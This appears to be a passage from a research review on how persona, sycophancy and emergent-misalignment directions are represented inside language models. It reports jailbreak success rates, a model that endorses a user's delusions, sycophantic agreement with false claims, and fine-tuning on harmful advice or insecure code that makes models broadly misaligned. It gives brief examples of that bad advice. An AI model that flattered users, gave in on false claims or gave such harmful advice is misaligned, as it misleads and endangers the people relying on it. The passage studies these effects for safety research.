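Lu and colleagues used a similar method to study how the characters a model can play relate to the helpful assistant it normally presents. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. A judge model removed answers that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

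The largest principal component of these vectors runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The model's default answers lay almost at the professional end, only 3% of the component's range from the extreme. On the next nine components they lay between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer extreme. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference-in-means:

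axis = mean(default answers) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

At the middle layer of each model, its cosine with the largest component was above 0.71.

The axis accounts for more of the variation between characters than any other component, but explaining 70% of the variation took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Every role answered the same questions, and averaging over them removes most differences in subject matter, which helps keep these numbers low. In ordinary chat, the components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

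*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 trait directions in one model. The largest component, related to intellect and competence, explained 37% of the variance, and the second, related to warmth, explained 22%. No other component reached 10%, so the effective dimension is about five. This compactness across traits is different from a single trait lying along one direction. If hundreds of traits mostly vary along a few shared dimensions, many of their vectors must overlap, and a vector for malice is likely to include much general unpleasantness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training, and suggest that the two may be intertwined.

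#### Steering and drift

Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to adopt other identities. When prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and less often with steering towards the assistant end.

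Lu and colleagues also tracked activations along the axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Activations stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. In one case, a user's family was worried about the user's beliefs, and Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real".

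In Lu and colleagues' regressions, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. A run of emotional messages could therefore produce most of the drift without any lasting change in the model, whereas the textbook describes drift as building up turn by turn.

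To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the component along the axis. With r as the axis scaled to length one, the rule is

x′ = x − r · min(rᵀx − τ, 0)

If τ is 2, the rule raises a component of 0.5 to 2 by adding 1.5r and leaves a component of 3 unchanged. The best settings applied the rule at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose those settings using the same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. In replays of the harmful conversations, the capped models stopped endorsing delusions and isolation.

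The axis measures distance from the assistant persona and does not by itself represent malice. The angel and demon personas lie about equally far along it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona does make harm more likely. Across 2,750 opening turns, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52.

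A shift along the axis also need not cause the changes that accompany it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on different descriptions of AI users, and all four resulting models moved away from the assistant end. When the axis was capped, endorsement of the learned beliefs stayed above 96%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that insecure-code training reduced the effective number of directions along which Qwen3's activations varied between role-play prompts. A uniform shift along one axis would leave that number unchanged, so the training did more than move the model away from the assistant.

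Short coding conversations may also make the assistant persona look more stable than it is. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial changes in how some of them described themselves and addressed the user. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. These changes in behaviour do not show whether the models' activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

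### Agreement, praise and sycophancy

"Sycophancy" covers both agreeing with a user's mistakes and flattering the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviours share a direction. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that knows the answer is 6 but replies "5" shows sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whichever answer follows.

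They built examples from arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, varying the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. They used only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general first, and later whether the claim it agrees with is true.

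Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change in the steered behaviour across layers, followed by the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
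| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation of praise from agreement is convincing. Praise was free to rise when the experimenters increased sycophantic agreement, and it hardly did.

The two kinds of agreement are harder to separate with these figures, because a single agreement direction would produce the same pattern. Before steering, the models accepted essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement in general could therefore only increase sycophantic agreement, and steering away from it could only reduce genuine agreement, since the first was already near its minimum and the second near its maximum.

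Better evidence comes from steering along each direction after removing the directions found for the other two behaviours. Steering still changed sycophantic agreement, so it does not depend only on the directions for genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested Qwen3 30B on common misconceptions, where it agreed with users' false claims 49.8% of the time before steering, so the rate could move either way. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. When they steered genuine agreement instead, the equivalent ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement can therefore be steered separately, but steering one affects the other more than the table suggests.

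In longer conversations, the results depended on the measure. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. The two directions raised the number of times the model reversed its position by nearly the same amount, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

A single sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy has several directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference-in-means vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so it can shift several at once. A developer who subtracts such a vector may also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

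### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) further divides sycophantic agreement into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In its test conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases, and the model either holds its position or gives in. For each model and subtype, Baez et al. collected 500 answers that held the position and 500 that gave in, and balanced their lengths.

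Researchers trained linear probes on one subtype of sycophancy, about either facts or opinions, and tested them on the other. These probes are classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of activations. Their scores are AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding probe scored 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions.

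Steering vectors showed the same contrast. In Gemma, the cosine between the factual and opinion vectors was 0.84, and either vector worked about equally well on both subtypes. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. Llama's opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11.

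The number of directions for sycophantic agreement therefore seems to depend on both the model and the definition of the trait. The shared conversation format might explain the high cosine in Gemma, since both vectors could represent giving in to the same stock phrases. But Llama's vectors were nearly perpendicular with the same format, so the format does not always make the directions similar. Two models are too few to show which difference between them matters. Baez and colleagues also warn that subtle differences between the datasets could have affected the directions.

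Using two vectors had a modest benefit. In Llama, a single combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while two separately weighted vectors reduced them to 9% and 7%. Some of the gain could come from having two adjustable strengths, which gives the experimenter more combinations to choose from.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even where one vector controls a trait, other vectors may do so equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this is unavoidable, because adding a vector that has no effect on the output to a steering vector gives a different vector that steers the model in the same way. The algebra is sound, but vectors with no effect may not exist. The matrix J of output sensitivities has many more rows than columns, since a model's vocabulary has many more entries than its residual stream has dimensions. Every direction could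 therefore affect the output, at least slightly. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath used activations on 200 prompts to estimate how much of the space is inert. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions. But activations on 200 prompts cannot vary along more than 199 directions in any model. The estimate also measures only where activations normally vary, and pushing them along a direction in which they rarely vary could still have a large effect.

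Their main experiment covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed a steering vector for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random perpendicular vectors to it. On 100 new prompts, they compared the answers steered by the original and altered vectors. They measured the differences with Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

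Results were less uniform in other tests. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is not negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The raw output scores show that the interventions were not strictly equivalent. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's output scores by 85% to 105% of the distance that steering had moved them, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. However, geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector of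 equal length changes the intervention by one vector length, while replacing the original with a random vector changes it by about √2 lengths. Qwen's ratios, from 0.67 to 0.73, are what one would expect if the perpendicular vectors were no more inert than any others. The perpendicular vectors changed the output, but mostly in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect.

Every modified vector in this experiment contained the whole original vector, so the experiment shows that a working vector still works when something is added to it, but not whether a different direction could replace it. The comparison of difference-in-means vectors with principal components does test replacement, but their scores could be similar because both steer weakly.

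Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide clearer evidence that quite different vectors can steer a model. They extracted vectors from early versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. The earliest usable vectors came from 0.22% of the way through pretraining and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model. Later vectors generally had larger effects. The result held less well in Apertus 8B, where most early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

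They also varied how they elicited the trait in OLMo, using character descriptions, dialogue or narration. The resulting vectors raised the average evil score, which started at 1.6, by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points respectively. However, a single score for malice doesn't distinguish between different kinds of evil behaviour. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers used to compute the vectors by motive, they found that sadism became more common early in training, while the vector was changing direction.

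These results are still compatible with one underlying direction for each trait. The early and late vectors have a cosine of 0.3, so they share a component, which could produce all of the steering. A sharper test would remove one vector's projection onto the other and steer with the remainder. If the trait still appeared, it would have more than one effective direction. Otherwise, the vectors would be imperfect estimates of the same direction.

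## The direction shared by models fine-tuned on bad advice

Persona vectors come from models prompted to misbehave. Models that become misaligned through training allow a stronger test of whether misalignment concentrates in a few directions. Researchers can fine-tune copies of one model on different kinds of bad data, extract a direction from each, and check whether the directions agree and whether one copy's direction also controls the others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* and found close agreement among models trained on bad advice. Later work has found shared components in such models, but the agreement breaks down when some of the training data is code.

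### Three sets of bad advice

Models trained on insecure code can give incoherent answers to general questions, which makes their misalignment hard to study, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from each. The medical answer says that taking any dietary supplement rules out donating blood for at least six months. The financial answer suggests that a parent who wants a savings account for a child's education consider cryptocurrencies instead. The sports answer advises a first-time skydiver to skip the extensive training.

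The medical dataset has 7,049 examples. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) call such data overt because the harm is visible in the answers, and call insecure code covert because nothing in the code or its comments discloses the flaw. Only the medical dataset came with a matched set of good answers, so experiments on the other two datasets lack the most natural control.

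Fine-tuning on bad advice can produce a lot of broad misalignment, even in small models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then asked each model 168 questions from outside the training domains. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, though they used different questions and a different judge.

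Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can easily weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on the same three datasets, each mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one, Qwen3 8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned on general questions, with a misalignment rate of 18%. The chat data may have hidden some of the misalignment instead of preventing it, since Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a similar mixture of insecure code and chat still misbehaved when a question resembled the training data.

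In all three datasets, a user asks for advice and an assistant answers in prose, so they share more than harmful content. Wang and colleagues generated incorrect answers in eight domains, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and found that all the advice datasets caused about the same amount of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. They attributed this to the common process that generated the advice, not to anything special about code. If a common process can make the amount of misalignment similar, it might also make the resulting directions more similar.

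### The direction and its ablation

Soligo and colleagues took the difference in means between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. The model gives both kinds of answer without being prompted to behave badly, so the experimenter can compare them directly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) reused this method in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the fullest later account of Soligo and colleagues' results. Soligo and colleagues studied fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and found cosines above 0.8 between the directions from different datasets in all but four layers. At a cosine of 0.8, 64% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so a sizeable component could still be specific to each dataset.

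Soligo and colleagues took the direction from layer 24 of one model and removed it at every layer, which cut that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it at layer 24 alone achieved most of that reduction, leaving 4%. They then removed the same direction from two models trained on other data, which reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. The direction therefore probably represents more than the subject matter of one dataset.

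Soligo and colleagues wrote that finding a single effective direction for misalignment does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. The same caution applies to refusal, because ablating one vector removed most refusals in models that also had other effective directions.

Soligo and colleagues also showed that a direction in a model's activations can differ from what training changes in its weights. One of their models had a rank-one adapter, and the single vector it adds had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from that vector cut misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The effects of the two vectors became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers therefore seem to turn the adapter's effect into the misalignment direction, and they concluded that the adapter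 needs this direction to cause misalignment.

Some evidence also comes from the weights. According to Nadaf's summary, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi et al., 2025) reported that fine-tunes on different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the ablations, because several fine-tunes of one model could change the same weights by teaching a similar style of answer, whether or not the answers are harmful.

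Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt both point out that the convergence result is limited because all the models started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. The experiments therefore show that several updates to one model resemble each other, not that different models represent misalignment in the same way.

### Shared attention heads

Two models could have the same direction in their activations but produce it with different components. Haseeb and Tahir tested for this in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used their three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 3B, each with a rank-32 adapter.

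Researchers first computed a misalignment direction for each model from 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Then they ran the original model and replaced one attention head's output with that of the same head in a fine-tuned model. If the activation at layer 23 turned towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction, the head had contributed to the misalignment shift. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked them.

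Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads, the chance of at least one head appearing in all three lists would be less than one in a thousand. Every top head was in layers 17 to 22, so a fairer comparison draws only from the 96 heads in those layers, but the chance is still only about 1.4%.

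Haseeb and Tahir next tested behaviour. As each model wrote its answers, they replaced the contributions of its top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers and, as a control, the average share when they did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
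| Top five | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In all three models, the top five heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets, and the answers remained coherent. The effect is large in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2, so it could be very small. Every figure comes from only nine test prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in each condition.

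Each top five also includes two heads outside the shared three. Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads alone by moving the outputs of these heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They then measured how much more likely a fixed misaligned answer was than a fixed aligned one under the recipient model. On average over the prompts, the transplanted outputs reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. The shared heads therefore have similar effects in the three models, at least when the models score prepared text.

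Some of the agreement is unsurprising given the design. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same texts, and the medical model had written all the prepared answers. Three closely related models reading identical texts would have similar directions even if training had changed them in different ways. The shared heads are better evidence, because their ranking depends on how training changed each head's output.

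The heads are only part of the mechanism. On ten validation prompts, transplanting the top five into the original model reproduced about 22% of the medical model's shift towards its misalignment direction, 48% of the financial model's and 52% of the sports model's.

### Training data in the form of code

Li and colleagues dispute the general claim of convergence. They extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B, and included datasets that do not look like advice, such as the original insecure code and a set of harmless but unpopular tastes, like a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on the tastes dataset also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote the medical and taste datasets as code. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the sentence about recorder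 solos.

| Starting model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
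| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row reproduces the finding of Soligo and colleagues in a different family of models. The Qwen rows suggest that the similarity between directions depends more on the format of the training data than on its content. Bad medical advice and odd musical tastes share little except that both are ordinary conversation, yet their directions have a cosine of 0.80. The medical advice and its translation into code have almost the same content, but their directions have a cosine of only 0.46.

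Part of the drop could come from noise. Models trained on data in code format showed less misalignment, so they may have given fewer misaligned answers from which to estimate a direction. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same true direction and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is about 0.49. Noise of this size could account for the cosine of 0.46. It is a weaker explanation for cosines near or below zero, because at least one estimate would have to contain almost none of the true direction.

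Li and colleagues also tested whether ablating a direction found in one model reduces misaligned answers in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence against a single direction that controls misalignment in both models, because ablating such a direction should have reduced the rate. The increase is harder to explain. Ablating a nearly perpendicular direction should have had little effect, unless that direction carries something that normally suppresses the medical model's misalignment. The ablation could also have pushed the activations far from their usual values. Ablating a random direction would have helped to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues compared only the three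 conditions.

The training method is another possible cause. Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the two Olmo models, whereas Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found that the two methods can have opposite effects on insecure-code training, so the cosine of −0.04 may not hold for models trained with adapters.

#### How much the format matters

The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment it causes. Li and colleagues trained models on medical advice, unpopular tastes and insecure code, each in a conversational version and a code version. In every comparison the code version caused less misalignment, by 52.5% on average.

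In at least some examples, the rewriting changed more than the format. In the original insecure-code dataset, the assistant writes, without comment, a pattern for checking web addresses that accepts some it should block. In the conversational version, the assistant recommends the same pattern and adds that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Openly dismissing the precaution makes the bad intent or carelessness much easier to detect, so some of the 52.5% may reflect how explicit the bad advice is.

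Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the effects of subject and task more cleanly. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a model on the bad answers in each. Misalignment spread more strongly to questions that shared the training task than to questions that shared the subject. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring was considerably more misaligned on tutoring questions in all three subjects than a model trained on bad critique.

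They found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where they could set the similarity of tasks and subjects exactly. The three standard datasets differ in subject but share the task of giving advice. This evidence suggests that the datasets are a weak test of convergence, because subject matters less than task.

The same experiments suggest that the misalignment caused by different tasks has something in common. When Askin and colleagues retrained the misaligned models on good answers, misalignment fell close to zero in almost all of the 12 combinations, whichever task had caused it. For example, training on good summaries could repair a model that bad advice had misaligned. This would be surprising if each task produced an entirely separate form of misalignment, although good answers might also restore the model's original behaviour without acting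 on the misalignment itself.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and found that it was sensitive to superficial features of the data. Misaligned models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on a little good data, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in answer length. As Nadaf points out, the paper gives no rates or significance tests, and the uneven lengths were in a dataset that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves.

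### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves worst on questions that it represents as similar to its training data. To test this, they collected 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran each question through the original model before any bad training and recorded the activation h at the last token. With μ as the average activation on the training prompts, the distance is

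d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The distance is 0 for a question that points in the same direction as the training average and 1 for a perpendicular one. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

Across 12 combinations of starting model and dataset, Li and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance and the harmfulness of the answer, so closer questions tended to receive more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The distance, which the experimenters could calculate in advance, therefore predicts an effect of the training.

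Distance predicts harmfulness less well for individual questions than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between questions. They also reported the layer with the best result for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, and an open-ended question leaves more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, distance had no strong link to open-endedness but still predicted harmfulness, so open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation.

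Zhang and colleagues found partial support in the activations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each test question overlapped with the training prompts. They then measured how closely the question's activation shift resembled those of the training prompts. In three fine-tunes of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, a curve based on the overlap explained 73% to 84% of the variation in resemblance at layer 32, compared with 3% to 5% for overlap with random vectors. At the final layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26% to 30%.

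Bakman and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output changes by

hΔW

The same ΔW applies to every prompt, so prompts with similar activations shift in similar ways. This could also explain why the bad-advice models converge. Li and colleagues found that medical, financial and sports questions lie close together in the activation space, while insecure code lies much further away. Three datasets that have similar activations and teach the same kind of bad answer are likely to change the model in nearly the same way.

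#### Distance and a shared direction

Li and colleagues present their distance account as an alternative to a general misalignment direction and to the idea that the model adopts an evil persona, but the accounts conflict less than this suggests. Distance predicts which questions receive harmful answers, while a direction describes how the activations differ when an answer is harmful. Both would be correct if training strengthened one direction mainly on questions that resemble the training data.

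Their comparison with an instructed persona has a similar weakness. They used a system prompt to tell four models to be evil and found an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same questions. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply install an evil persona. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma, so instructed personas also depended on the question in some models. The comparison does show that fine-tuning and instruction spread harmful behaviour across questions differently, which is a good reason not to assume that a persona vector extracted with prompts describes a fine-tuned model.

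Distance also fails to predict the effects of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question or paraphrased it, harmfulness often changed a lot, but the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. They then used regression on the 822 questions to find a direction along which the original model's activations best predicted the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores. This direction predicted the effects of the wording changes with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. The difference-in-means direction did worse in all six tests, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. A single direction can therefore predict harmful answers, but Li and colleagues had to fit it separately for each model and dataset.

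### Narrow misalignment has separate directions

Bakman and colleagues applied the method of Soligo and colleagues to a different kind of training, in which every answer was appropriate in context. The models carried the behaviour over to contexts where it was wrong, an effect the researchers call context confusion. For example, they trained models to select animals by sex for breeding, and then asked about fairness between men and women at work. Answers in a second dataset recommended sharing or keeping research data, and the test questions concerned the private data of app users. A third dataset described dangerous acts by animals and soldiers, and the test questions concerned ordinary people's safety.

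In four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, training on animal breeding raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. The rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. The misalignment stayed mostly within the matching domain. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model's rate of misaligned answers exceeded 2%.

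Bakman and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction for each of three domains. Steering the original models along these directions caused more misalignment than steering along a random one, but the three directions were nearly perpendicular. The researchers take this as strong evidence that no single "evilness" vector exists across their datasets.

This is consistent with the convergence among models trained on bad advice, because context confusion is not broad misalignment. There is little reason to expect a model that is unfair to women but otherwise well behaved to have the same fault as one that is careless with private data. The test questions also differed between domains, which could reduce the cosines further. The result is more useful as a check on the method, since it shows that difference-in-means does not automatically give similar directions for everything a judge labels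 misaligned. The cosines above 0.8 therefore need to be explained by something the bad-advice models share.

The same experiments provide causal evidence that similarity between the training and test questions contributes to misalignment. During fine-tuning, Bakman and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the average test-question activation from the activations of the training questions, which made the two sets of activations less alike. In most settings, this substantially reduced misalignment on the test questions. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well, with an average final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may account for part of the reduction.

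### Similar data and a common starting model

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning the same starting model on different datasets with a similar format produces a common direction. Soligo and colleagues found this convergence in Qwen and Li and colleagues found it in Olmo, so it is not limited to one experiment. Nadaf measured the activation shifts of the three published bad-advice models and also found close agreement, with a score of 0.90 compared to 0.11 for random adapters. The successful ablations across models show that the common direction affects behaviour.

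The evidence for a direction common to all emergent misalignment is much weaker. In Olmo, the direction from insecure code, the dataset that revealed emergent misalignment, does not resemble the medical advice direction or suppress the medical model's misalignment. The experiments on format, task and distance all suggest why the directions from the advice datasets would resemble each other more than the one from code. All the directions could still share a component alongside larger components specific to each format, which is consistent with the cosine of 0.46 between the directions for medical advice and its code version.

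The comparison is restricted to models fine-tuned from one starting model partly because of how similarity is measured. Individual coordinates of a residual stream have no special meaning, so the cosine between directions from two separately trained models would be uninformative. In the intermediate case of two models that share their pretraining, Drake and Eberstadt transferred a direction from one to the other and produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, and they describe the structure as partly shared, not as a single universal axis.

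Models that share a common direction may still misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions from each dataset's own domain and compared most of the models with others trained on good answers to the same prompts. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The main ablation results for bad-advice models use one overall rate, so they don't show whether removing the common direction reduces all these behaviours or mainly the ones that the test questions elicit.

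## Misaligned-persona features found with sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means returns one vector even if fine-tuning strengthens several mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder may be able to separate them, because researchers can test its latents one at a time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found one latent that controls emergent misalignment especially strongly. They also found nine others that produce it but often lead to different kinds of misbehaviour.

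### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with pretraining text as input. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at each token. They then applied it, without further training, to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data.

They compared the models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens and questions, then computed

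increase = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

Wang and colleagues then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. A judge model graded the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, choosing the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. From these they kept the ten latents with the highest misalignment scores. Subtracting these latents' directions from the fine-tuned models reduced the models' misalignment.

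The size of the increase poorly predicted a latent's effect. None of the nine latents that increased more than #10 reached the final ten, but #573 did. The procedure can also miss latents that cause misalignment without becoming much more active. These never reach the steering test, because the procedure first selects latents by how much their activations differ between the two models (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

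Ranking latents by increase also misses those that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents that decreased most after training on bad advice. Several relate to helpful-assistant personas and are causally linked to aligned behaviour. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore involves a loss of the assistant persona as well as a gain in harmful ones.

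### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

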